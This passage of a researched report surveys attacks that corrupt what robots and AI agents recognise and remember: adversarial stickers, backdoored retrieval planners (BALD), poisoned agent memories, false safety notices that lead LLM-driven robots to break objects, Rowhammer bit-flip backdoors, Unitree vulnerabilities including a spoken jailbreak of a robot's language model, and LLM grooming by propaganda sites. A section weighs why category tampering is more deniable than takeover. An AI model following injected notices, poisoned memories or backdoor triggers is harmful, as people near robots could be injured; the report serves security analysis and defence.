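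In 37 of the 40 cases, the wrong object was the sticker itself. In the other three, it was a knife in front of the sticker, because the writing was visible behind the knife in the cropped image. In the 19 episodes where the attack failed, the angle or an obstruction kept the sticker's score below the threshold.

In several episodes the robot labelled the sticker early, explored elsewhere for some seconds and then returned to the stored position to pick it up, so the label remained stored while the sticker was out of view. The sticker was visible again at the moment of the pick in all 40 cases. The software used only the stored label at that point, but the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if someone had removed the sticker after the first sighting.

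One remedy that Iranmanesh and Liu propose is to run the classifier again just before the robot grasps something. But if the sticker is still in view, the same classifier would probably repeat its mistake. A different kind of classifier, or a view from another angle, would be a better check.

### What would carry over to people

The study used only household objects, but its storage mechanism would also apply to people, because the grid stores whatever label it receives and the planner reads "person" the same way it reads "cup".

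It is less certain that a sticker could make the robot mislabel a person in the first place. The robot used CLIP only to decide whether an item was the requested object, so a person would be at risk mainly if someone had sent the robot to fetch a box and the person was wearing or carrying the word "box". A person also has a face, arms and legs that could outweigh the word, whereas a sheet of paper has few visual features besides the word printed on it. The three knives are a closer comparison, since the word outweighed the appearance of a real object, but three cases are too few to establish a rate.

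If a worker walks away after the robot has stored them as a box, the robot will arrive at an empty spot. The danger is greater for someone who stays still, such as a patient in bed or a mechanic kneeling beside a machine.

The attack changed only the label, not the measured position or shape. A path planner would still steer the robot around the person on the way to somewhere else, but would bring it close if the person was the object to be fetched. The simulator used the gripper's distance to the object to decide whether a grasp succeeded and didn't model contact, so the study can't show what the gripper would do to a person. A separate, live person detector might also stop the robot before it reached the person. The study supports the claim that a false label can last and direct a robot's movements, but its 67.8% is not an estimate of how often a robot would try to pick up a person.

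### Planners that look up documents

A planner based on a language model can look up documents using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software converts a description of the current situation into a vector, compares it with the vectors of stored texts, and adds the closest matches to the planner's prompt. An attacker must therefore plant a text that the software will retrieve and that will then change the plan.

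*Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called knowledge injection, one of a set named BALD. The attacker first publishes a language model with a backdoor that responds to certain words, then adds a text containing those words to the victim's knowledge base. The text is factually correct and describes a particular scene in detail, so the software retrieves it when the robot or vehicle encounters a similar scene. The words then activate the backdoor, although nobody has tampered with the user's request.

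In a highway simulator, the attack caused a wrong lane change in 100% of trials with GPT-3.5, 96.8% with LLaMA 2 and 95.2% with PaLM 2. On a second driving dataset, where the intended result was a crash into an obstacle, it succeeded in 35.5% of trials with each model. The planted text for that dataset described a more common scene, and the software often retrieved something else. Whenever it retrieved the planted text, the attack worked. In every attacked trial in a household simulator, GPT-3.5 planned to put a knife on a bed.

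Adding correct documents did not reliably help. Jiao and colleagues found that PaLM 2 mostly ignored the planted example when the prompt contained two extra harmless ones, but GPT-3.5 still followed it almost every time with ten. All three models are now several generations old, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

BALD used a corrupted model and a true record, so it also doesn't show that a false record can mislead a sound model. Gong and colleagues accordingly classify it as an attack on the model. If the model is sound, the attacker has to put harmful content into the record itself.

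### Planted experience

An agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools. Many newer agents save records of past tasks and retrieve them when a similar task comes up. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an attack that plants false records through the agent's normal input. The agent retrieves them in later sessions because they resemble the new task, so the attacker needs neither a trigger nor access to the model.

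*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) extends this to teams of agents. The agents share records of earlier tasks and are told in their prompt that each record was kept because the team's success was verified. A dishonest member can add misleading guidance during a task that the team still completes. The success then counts in favour of the guidance, although the guidance may not have contributed to it.

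*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of memory poisoning on two agents and reports an average attack success rate of 50.46%. Agents that read and wrote their memories more readily were more vulnerable, and existing defences against malicious prompts gave only partial protection. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent can use an entry weeks after it was written. This delay may be one reason the defences fall short, because a check on one exchange at a time never covers both the writing and the use.

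These three experiments used software agents, not robots. In a robot, a false account might describe the figure beside the loading door as a mannequin that the robot had moved aside without trouble on earlier runs. The planner could retrieve this account whenever it had a task near that door, even if the robot's detector correctly reported a person there.

Accurate memories can also endanger people when circumstances have changed. *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory* (2026) gave a simulated rescue robot a memory of one way of working, taken from 209 that earlier human-robot teams had developed. The memory seemed to improve early coordination, but the simulated victims were harmed more on average than without it, probably because rocks fell when the robot cleared large ones in harder scenarios. There was no attacker, and the robot never mistook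 the victims for objects.

### False reports in a team of robots

Robots that work together also act on one another's reports. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested this in a simulated kitchen. In one version of the attack, the robots received a false safety notice that a mug and an egg were contaminated, with instructions to break them. One language model chose the whole team's actions from a single prompt, so a notice placed in one robot's observations could also influence its teammates. The attack worked less often, but still sometimes succeeded, when each robot had a separate model call. The notice went straight into the prompt as text, so a robot that had to read it with a camera would probably be fooled less often.

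In *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of up to nine robots. An outsider who could talk to only one robot persuaded it to repeat an unsupported claim, such as one about an inspection, a risk or a handover. A robot might refuse such a claim from a stranger but accept it from a teammate. In one warehouse patrol using the Qwen3 model, all six robots accepted the claim, and on average 5.6 of the six possible violations followed. Checking each claim's origin and evidence cut the violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6%.

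These claims spread through messages and did not need a permanent record. If a team saves its members' reports, the claim can outlast the conversation. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), poisoned content spreads more readily through shared memory than separate memories.

Robots have one advantage over agents that only exchange text, which is that they can go and look. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, calculated how much this helps when one dishonest robot contributes to a shared map and each check uses up part of a limited budget. If the dishonest robot's neighbours choose at random which entries to check, the probability q that at least one of them checks a given false entry is

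q ≥ 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − 1/Eⱼ)^sⱼ

Here Eⱼ is the largest number of unchecked entries that neighbour j chooses from, sⱼ is the number of checks it makes while the entry is unchecked, and ∏ multiplies the terms for all neighbours. With three neighbours, 20 entries and five checks each, q is at least 54%. With one neighbour it is at least 23%. Entries made late in the mission are safer for the attacker because fewer checks follow.

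Anand and Pappas found that an attacker does the most damage with a few very large false values in the entries least likely to be checked when checks are rare, and with small errors hidden in the measurement noise when checks are common. Their map holds numerical measurements, not categories. An entry that says either "person" or "box" can't be slightly wrong, so an attacker who switched the label would have to rely on nobody checking it. A second robot would also be more likely to expose a switched label than a small numerical error, provided that its detector worked.

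### One changed link in a hierarchy of classes

Engineers can also write a knowledge base by hand, as a hierarchy in which each class inherits the rules of the classes above it. The following example is an illustration, not a reported attack. A warehouse robot's knowledge base has these entries:

| Class | A kind of | Rules attached to the class |
|---|---|---|
| Living thing | – | Never grip or lift |
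| Person | Living thing | Stay 1.2 metres away; slow down within 3 metres; give way |
| Worker | Person | None of its own |
| Movable object | – | May be pushed, lifted or stacked |

To find the rules for an individual x, the planner collects the rules of its class and of every class above it:

R(x) = ⋃ R_c, for every class c in A(x)

A(x) is the set of those classes, R_c is the set of rules attached to class c, and ⋃ combines the sets. For a worker, A(x) contains worker, person and living thing, so the robot keeps its distance, slows down, gives way and never grips the worker.

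Now someone changes one entry so that a worker is a kind of movable object. A(x) then contains only worker and movable object. None of the four protective rules now applies to workers, and the robot is allowed to push, lift and stack them. This affects every worker on the site, whereas changing the class of one individual would have removed protection only from that person.

An engineer who reads the rules will find them all unchanged. The detector still correctly outputs "worker", so testing its accuracy will not reveal the tampering either. The mistake appears only if someone checks which rules apply to a worker.

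A consistency check may help, depending on what else the knowledge base contains. Suppose it also states that nothing can be both a living thing and a movable object. If the editor had added the new link and left the old one, the software could detect the contradiction. Because the editor replaced the old link, that contradiction does not arise. The software could still find one if other facts implied that workers are people, for example that every worker holds a site badge and only people hold site badges.

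*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, a system whose protection also depends on stored categories. It reads a text version of the robot's map, generates safety rules for that scene and blocks plans that break them. In one test, an attacker tried to make the robot knock an unstable object onto a pedestrian, and RoboGuard blocked the plan. Because the rules are based on the map, a map that listed the pedestrian as an object could leave RoboGuard without a rule to block that plan.

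### How records compare with corrupted weights

False records and corrupted weights differ in how long they last, how many robots they affect and how easily someone can repair them.

| What is corrupt | Persistence | Reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic map | Until a new label replaces the old one | One site, and every robot that shares the map | Delete the entry, remove the cause and scan again |
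| Memory of past tasks | Until deletion, and longer if the robot has built on it | One robot, or all that share the memory | Find the entry and everything derived from it |
| Knowledge base | Until someone corrects it | Every robot that consults it | Restore an earlier version |
| Model weights | Until replacement, often despite fine-tuning | Every robot that runs the model | Retrain or replace the model |

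Corrupted weights can affect more robots than a false map entry, which usually matters in only one building, because one model may run on thousands of robots at unrelated sites. But a false record can take effect the next time the planner reads it, while a backdoor in the weights stays inactive until its trigger appears. A false record in a central knowledge base can take effect just as quickly and affect many robots. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends verifying shared knowledge before a whole fleet uses it.

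Once someone has found the error, a record is much easier to repair than a model's weights. An engineer can read "a worker is a kind of movable object" and correct it in a minute, but can't find the equivalent in the weights. Deleting an entry can be harder, because the vector databases that hold many agents' memories often only mark it as deleted. According to *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), actually removing it requires a resource-intensive clean-up of the whole store. A filter can also keep a poisoned entry out of the planner's prompt while the entry stays in the store, which is why *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) measures use and persistence separately. If the filter later fails or someone switches it off, the entry can be used again.

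The error may also have spread to other records. An agent can summarise an old memory into a new one or learn a skill from it, and deleting the original doesn't remove these. Gong and colleagues note that robots often lack unified records of where their data came from, which makes such copies hard to trace. A corrected map can also become wrong again: if the sticker is still on the table, the robot can write the same false label on its next visit. If the operator uses the robot's logs to train the next model, the false labels become poisoned training data, which correcting the map doesn't remove.

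## Altered model files, program records and software updates

An intruder who can write to a robot's computer, or to the files a supplier sends it, can edit stored files directly, whereas a false map entry gets in through the robot's own sensors and software. The files open to editing include the model's weights, the list that turns class numbers into names, settings such as confidence thresholds, users' saved programs, and updates, which can replace all the others at once.

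### Class lists and thresholds

The class list and the confidence threshold (the lowest score at which the software accepts a detection) are usually short entries in a settings file.

In an invented example, a warehouse robot's detector scores every class separately. For a worker standing four metres away, it gives class 0 a score of 0.82 and class 7 a score of 0.30. The table shows the label that reaches the planner after different edits. The weights and the camera image are the same in every row.

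| Edit | Class list | Thresholds | Label for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 = person, 7 = pallet | 0.50 for both | Person |
| Names swapped | 0 = pallet, 7 = person | 0.50 for both | Pallet |
| Person threshold raised | 0 = person, 7 = pallet | Person 0.90, pallet 0.50 | None |
| Both thresholds changed | 0 = person, 7 = pallet | Person 0.90, pallet 0.25 | Pallet |

If the software keeps only the highest-scoring class for each box, changing both thresholds would leave the worker with no label instead of the wrong one.

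The weights would be identical to the supplier's original, and a test of the model alone would give the usual accuracy. A test of the whole robot would quickly expose the swapped names, because the robot would treat every worker as a pallet and give way to pallets.

A raised threshold is harder to notice. Suppose the worker's score rises from 0.55 at ten metres to 0.92 at two metres. With a threshold of 0.50, the robot recognises the worker at ten metres, but with a threshold of 0.90 it does so only at about two. At 1.5 metres per second, that leaves 1.3 seconds instead of 6.7 before the robot reaches the worker. The robot can still brake within about 0.6 metres, so an engineer who tested it by stepping in front of it would see it stop. But if it is supposed to slow down three metres from a person, it now starts too late. Engineers also raise thresholds for legitimate reasons, such as reducing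 false alarms, so the new value could pass for ordinary tuning.

### Changing one bit of a model in memory

Researchers have planted a backdoor in a model by changing a single bit in its weights, even though the weights contain no readable entry for "person". They used Rowhammer, a weakness in computer memory. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. A program that rapidly reads some rows can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row and flip a bit there, even without permission to write to that part of the memory.

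Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, call their attack OneFlip. It targets models that store each weight as a 32-bit number made up of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa:

v = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa)

A weight of 0.75 in the model's final layer connects one internal feature to one class. It has an exponent of 126 and a mantissa of 0.5. Flipping the last bit of the exponent raises it to 127, which doubles the weight to 1.5.

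In their example, the feature normally has a value of about 0.1, so the larger weight adds less than 0.1 to that class's score and rarely changes the result. The trigger is a pattern computed to raise the feature to about 10, which then adds 10 × 1.5 = 15 to the score. The feature adds less to the other classes' scores, because most weights in such models lie between −1 and 1.

Li, Meng and colleagues tested this on four image collections. The trigger produced the attacker's chosen class in 99.6% of cases on average, while accuracy on normal images fell by 0.06 percentage points. The other methods they tried on the same models needed from about 20 to more than 8,000 flipped bits. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports 98.9% success with quantized models, which store their weights in compressed form and are common on devices with little memory. Both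 studies tested models that assign one class to a whole image, not person detectors.

The attacker must know the model's architecture and weights and be able to run a program on the same machine. The machine's memory must also have a weak cell in a usable position. Li, Meng and colleagues found 22,918 weak cells on two computers with older DDR3 and DDR4 memory. *ROBBIN* (2026) reports that only 0.05% of cells are vulnerable and that their positions differ between devices. Rowhammer can also flip other bits by accident, and one stray flip in a sign or exponent can ruin the model. When the OneFlip paper came out in August 2025, nobody had seen the method used in a real attack, according to Johnivan (2025) in *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable*.

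OneFlip normally changes only the copy of the model in memory, so checking the file on disk would not reveal the backdoor, and reloading the model would remove it. The backdoor becomes permanent if the attacker flips the bit at the end of training, before the developer saves the model.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) extended Rowhammer to the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. The attack produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight can multiply the weight by 65,536, and one such flip in each of five image models reduced their accuracy by 56% to 80%. SecurityWeek reports that accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1% in one case. A robot whose detector failed this badly would be dangerous, but its operator would soon notice, and the attacker would not control which wrong labels the detector produced.

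The GPUHammer attacker needs only ordinary user rights but must share the GPU with the victim. The attack also requires error correction, which repairs flipped bits, to be off. Nvidia advised customers to turn it on, but *GPUThor* (2026) has since defeated it, producing up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the new attack works on four Nvidia workstation cards and gives an ordinary program full control of the host computer.

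A robot's own computer normally runs only its owner's software, so someone who can run a program there has probably broken in already. Rowhammer is a more realistic threat to robots whose detector or planner runs on a shared cloud server.

### The Unitree vulnerabilities

In 2026 researchers published several flaws in robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids. Three of them concern stored programs, uploaded files and updates, and each of the three has a number in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws.

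The vulnerability CVE-2026-27510 affects the Go2 robot dog. Owners can build their own programs in an Android app, which stores them in a database on the phone and sends them to the robot. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-27510 Detail*, the robot ran this code without checking its content or whether anyone had altered it. The code ran as root, with unrestricted control of the robot's computer. Someone with access to the phone could therefore change a saved program, and the altered version would run when the owner pressed its assigned button, even after a restart. Owners can also share programs through the app's marketplace, and a malicious program could take over every robot that imported and ran it.

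The flaw affects firmware versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.11. Laflamme, who found it with a colleague, writes in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026) that Unitree reproduced the attack in November 2025 and released a patch, version 1.1.13, on 24 February 2026. The company also began vetting programs uploaded to the marketplace. A related flaw, CVE-2026-27509, lets an attacker run code on the robot without logging in. Laflamme expects this second flaw to remain unfixed on the EDU version of the Go2, which Unitree sells for research and education.

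CVE-2026-76639 affects the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* describes three weaknesses that together gave root access to anyone on the same network. One control interface required no login, any program on the robot could read an encryption key, and the function for uploading "knowledge" files did not restrict them to their intended folder. An attacker could therefore place a file among the scripts that the robot runs. The attack used the upload function to deliver code, but the function might also accept a false document for the robot to look up. The published descriptions don't cover that possibility.

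*Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a report in the Russian magazine Хакер, lists the affected versions as hardware V1.0 with firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 and reports that Laflamme, who also found this flaw, reproduced the attack on four robots. The compromised computer controls the camera, speaker and motors. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that there was still no confirmed fix the day after the disclosure on 27 August 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, is said to block the attack, although Laflamme has not checked it.

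Unitree encrypts its updates, but according to the NVD entry for CVE-2026-1442, an attacker can obtain the key material needed to decrypt them. The attacker could then change an update and repackage it, and the robot would accept the altered version. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026, and the entry lists no fix. At that time there was no publicly known way to get an altered update onto a robot without its owner noticing, so an attacker would have had to trick the owner into installing it or find another way in. Encryption keeps an update's contents secret, but a digital signature is needed to prove who made it.

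An altered software update could change a robot's categories the most, because it could replace the weights, class list and thresholds together. The three disclosures show that intruders could have reached files of this kind, but none reports that anyone used such access to change what a robot recognises as a person.

Other manufacturers have similar problems. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes a flaw that could have let attackers take complete control of Universal Robots' collaborative arms, which work beside people. Universal Robots fixed the flaw in software version 5.25.1, and there was no known attack. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites a new public database in which only 127 of 255 robot flaws (about half) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software.

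### The hijacked humanoid at GEEKCon

In late 2025, two researchers from the security company Darknavy hijacked a Unitree humanoid at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that they used a spoken command to exploit a flaw in the robot's built-in AI agent. They then used this robot to infect another, which was not connected to the internet, in less than three minutes. On their instruction, a hijacked robot punched a mannequin to the ground.

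Qu et al. outline in their conference talk *Skynet Starter Kit* how one spoken or typed sentence bypassed the restrictions on a Unitree robot's language model and led to root access. Together with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, this gave them control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet.

*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a separate demonstration of the takeover for a reporter. After about a minute, the light on the robot's head changed from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao Xuangan of Darknavy said the attack bypasses the official controller and activates the motors directly.

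### Takeover compared with category tampering

The researchers made the robot hit the mannequin by giving it commands. They didn't need to change its categories, because a command to swing an arm works whether the software labels the target as a person, a mannequin or a box.

For an intruder with full control of a robot, sending a command is usually more effective than changing a category, because a command takes effect immediately and against a chosen target. A changed category harms someone only if a person later comes near the robot, the planner relies on the label and no independent safeguard stops the machine. In *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), the security company Recorded Future forecasts that a major incident within ten years is almost certain. Its examples are a factory shutdown, an injury caused by a hijacked robot and industrial espionage, none of which requires changing a category.

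An intruder might still prefer changing categories to taking over the robot, partly because the tampering is harder to recognize. A robot with a raised person threshold still obeys its controller and shows no warning light. A takeover can also stay hidden at first, since an altered Go2 program does nothing until the owner presses a button. But an inspector who found that program would see code that doesn't belong on the robot, whereas a threshold of 0.90 looks like a setting an engineer might have chosen.

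Deniability is probably a stronger reason. The log of Uber's car in Tempe contained many wrong classes, although nobody had tampered with the car. If an attacked robot hit someone and left a similar log, investigators could easily blame an ordinary detector error. Commands sent straight to the motors would be harder to explain that way. But comparing the robot's files with the manufacturer's copies would expose an altered class list or threshold. A bit flipped in memory would disappear when the model was reloaded, but flipping one is much harder than editing a file.

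An altered update could spread a hidden program across a fleet as easily as a changed class list, so the ability to reach many robots does not clearly favour either method. All Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), so one flaw can affect many of them. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes an earlier attack in which an infected robot could find and take over others within Bluetooth range. However, someone would shut down a hundred robots that suddenly attacked people, while a hundred that recognised people slightly too late might stay in service for months.

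Category tampering makes the most sense for attackers who can't take control of the robot. These include people who label training images for a supplier and bystanders with stickers. A company that supplies only a detector's weights can change what the detector reports but can't order the robot to move. If it supplies a VLA, it can also corrupt the robot's movements, as the backdoor experiments showed. People who could only run a program on a shared server used to be in this group too, because early GPU attacks could damage a model but not take over the computer. With GPUThor, they may be able to do both.

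Keeping a robot offline blocks intruders who rely on the internet, but it doesn't protect against corrupted data or models that the owner installs. The GEEKCon demonstration suggests that a hijacked robot can also take over an offline robot nearby.

An intruder's access may also be temporary. Until July 2026, Unitree's cloud service would give any account holder the key to someone else's G1 EDU. Unitree then added an ownership check, which closed that route to anyone who did not already have a key. An intruder who expected to lose access might first change a threshold, because an update that fixes the security flaw may not reset the robot's local settings. After a break-in, the operator therefore needs to install the patch and compare the settings, class list and weights with trusted copies.

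## Recorded cases of deliberate data corruption in deployed AI systems

People have deliberately corrupted AI systems in everyday use, mainly spam filters, chatbots and AI assistants, but there is no report that anyone has used the Unitree flaws to change a robot's categories. The evidence comes from attacks by real adversaries, researchers' tests on commercial products, and unconfirmed reports. An attack may be certain even when its effect is unknown.

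### False reports to a spam filter

Gmail users can correct the spam filter by reporting a message as "not spam". Spammers have exploited this by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, so that the filter would learn to let similar ones through. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's defences against abuse, Bursztein (2018) counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

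This is label flipping by a real adversary. In an invented example, ordinary users have labelled 1,000 messages containing a certain phrase, 950 of them as spam. If the spammers' accounts add 3,000 false "not spam" reports on messages with that phrase, the share labelled as spam falls from 95% to 24%. Bursztein documents the four attempts but does not say whether any of them got more spam through.

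A robot maker would be open to the same attack if it let customers correct the robot's labels and then retrained its detector on the corrections.

### Tay's offensive posts

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to imitate a young American, on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist messages. Microsoft apologised, suspended the chatbot and deleted as many as 96,000 posts, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016). Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research division, blamed the posts on a group of users who had coordinated an attack exploiting a vulnerability that the company did not describe.

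The evidence that Microsoft's chatbot Tay was a case of data poisoning is mixed, although people often cite it as one. Users certainly attacked Tay and caused harm, but it is uncertain whether they lastingly corrupted the model. They reportedly produced some of the offensive posts by asking Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning, but Tay generated others itself. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*) that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which doesn't show how much Tay had learned from them.

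### Planted memories in AI assistants

Many AI assistants save facts about a user and use them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to add advertising to these memories. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, which opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

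Microsoft's researchers found the attempts by examining links to AI assistants in email traffic. Over 60 days, they identified 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in fields including health and finance. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools for building the buttons were freely available.

In a demonstration with a made-up website, one click added the site to the assistant's memory as a trusted source. The success of the real attempts varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft does not say how many users had their assistant's memory changed. It also reports that it could no longer reproduce several earlier problems after adding protections.

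The 31 companies' requests show that people will try to plant memories outside the laboratory, even to get a product recommended. These requests were easy to find because each contained a readable instruction to remember something, which a false entry such as "mannequin beside the loading door" would lack.

### The Pravda network and chatbots' answers

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 and about six million in 2025, when it had 370 sites (cited in Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA*).

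Few people read these sites, so researchers suspect that the articles are meant for AI systems. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that a journalist at the German broadcaster NDR reached that conclusion after analysing hundreds of thousands of articles from the German version. The researchers who named the tactic "LLM grooming" write more cautiously of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

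DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's sites in Wikipedia's references, in notes that X users attach to posts, and in chatbots' answers. But tests of how often chatbots repeat the network's false claims have produced very different results.

| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* | False claims from the network, put to ten chatbots | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
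| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 questions, put to four chatbots | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited the network |
| NewsGuard, January 2026, cited by Pplware | Five false claims linked to the network | About half repeated the claim as true |
| NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) | 30 questions on Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, put to six chatbots | About three quarters debunked the claim |
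| GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage, put to two models | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of questions. The April 2025 test used some widely debunked claims and some obscure ones, and almost all of the 34 answers that cited the network were about the obscure ones. GDI, which studies disinformation, asked only about topics on which Kremlin-aligned sites had little competition.

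The tests also differ in what they count as repeating a claim. GDI included answers that repeated a claim but added a warning. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers in which it repeated one, and Mistral Large did so in 48%. Those are roughly 20% and 34% of all their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that NewsGuard's first test did not separate repeated claims from claims the chatbot had flagged as disinformation.

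A chatbot's accuracy can also depend on the language of the question. Pplware reports that the broadcaster France 24 asked Microsoft's Copilot whether a Danish student had died in an attack on a Ukrainian flying school. Copilot correctly called the story false in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. NPR tested only in English, so its fairly reassuring result may not hold for smaller languages.

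There is little evidence that the network has changed any model's weights. Chatbots that search the web can retrieve a false article when they answer, much as a robot's planner can retrieve a false document. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* attributes most of the citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published almost nothing, and reports little evidence of successful grooming. Both explanations can be true, because an adversary can deliberately publish on topics that reliable sources have barely covered. A robot's knowledge base could have the same weakness if it held only one document about a place or a machine.

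A chatbot may still agree with a false claim when told to exclude the sites that spread it. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which cut the number of answers drawing on them from 30 of 34 to one. Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 of the 34 answers without the list and 13 with it, but the sample is too small to show whether the list affected how often it agreed. At least one developer has removed the network's sites from a language model's training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes.

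### Sabotage of training at ByteDance

The case closest to tampering with a model's files happened at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, though the most serious allegation is unproven. In October 2024 the company announced that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training that summer. TechNode (2024) reports that the company denied any effect on its online services and said the rumour that the incident had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost millions of dollars was exaggerated.

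ByteDance sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million), according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). A court found a breach of contract and ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages, as ITHome's *挑战李飞飞* reports. ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

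Tian admits that he stopped another intern's programs about five times in ten days, but denies poisoning anything. Former colleagues allege much more extensive interference in a report they published that month. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises their timeline, which runs from March 2024 to 30 July, when they say they caught him in the act. It also warns that the report is one side's account. ifeng checked the backgrounds of three named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on one of the affected projects. This supports the report's authenticity but doesn't prove the allegations.

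The colleagues say someone altered the weights of a language model in a shared folder. One project, LlamaGen, used that model to turn captions into vectors, which taught an image generator what each picture showed. With altered weights, the generator would learn from wrong vectors even though every picture and caption was correct. According to 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026), training recovered after the project's lead downloaded a fresh copy of the model, and a later check found that the shared copy had changed. The report also alleges that scripts replaced software files and restored their old modification dates so that the failures looked random.

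The affected models were research models still in training and had not been deployed. If the account is true, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took months to find the cause, even though the training was visibly failing. They would have had less reason to investigate if the tampering had planted a backdoor instead.

Deleted data is easier to notice than falsified data. In another case in Beijing, an engineer ran a command that deleted 89 terabytes of a company's data, including training material and models, and staff discovered it after 17 hours. He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). Prosecutors call it Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models, though he erased the data rather than falsifying it.

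### Tests on commercial driver-assistance systems

Cars with driver assistance are the widely sold product most similar to a robot that moves among people. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put a short strip of tape on a 35 mph speed sign. The Mobileye camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the cruise control began to accelerate the car. A newer Mobileye camera did not make the same error. This was an evasion attack, and it did not involve a pedestrian.

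Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested published traffic-sign attacks on several commercial cars in 2025. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but most did much worse than the original research suggested. An important reason was that many commercial systems store a sign once they recognise it and keep it in force until the car passes its position.

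This memory makes it much harder to hide a sign, because the attack must succeed in every frame, as with clothing that has to fool a tracker. Inventing a sign takes only one success. If an attack works in a share p of n independent frames, its chances are

P(hide) = pⁿ and P(invent) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where "invent" means making the system detect a sign that isn't there. With 20 frames, an attack that hides the sign in 90% of them succeeds only 12% of the time. An attack that invents a sign in just 10% of frames succeeds 88% of the time. If an attack's successes cluster in certain frames, the effect is weaker but not reversed. Wang and colleagues also found false signs easier to create than they had expected.

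For a robot, the same design would help protect people whose clothing hides them from its detector, since one correct detection would be enough to keep the person on the map. It would make things worse if a false "box" label were just as hard to replace. A maker could reduce that risk by letting "person" replace an object label immediately but requiring much stronger evidence to change "person" to an object label.

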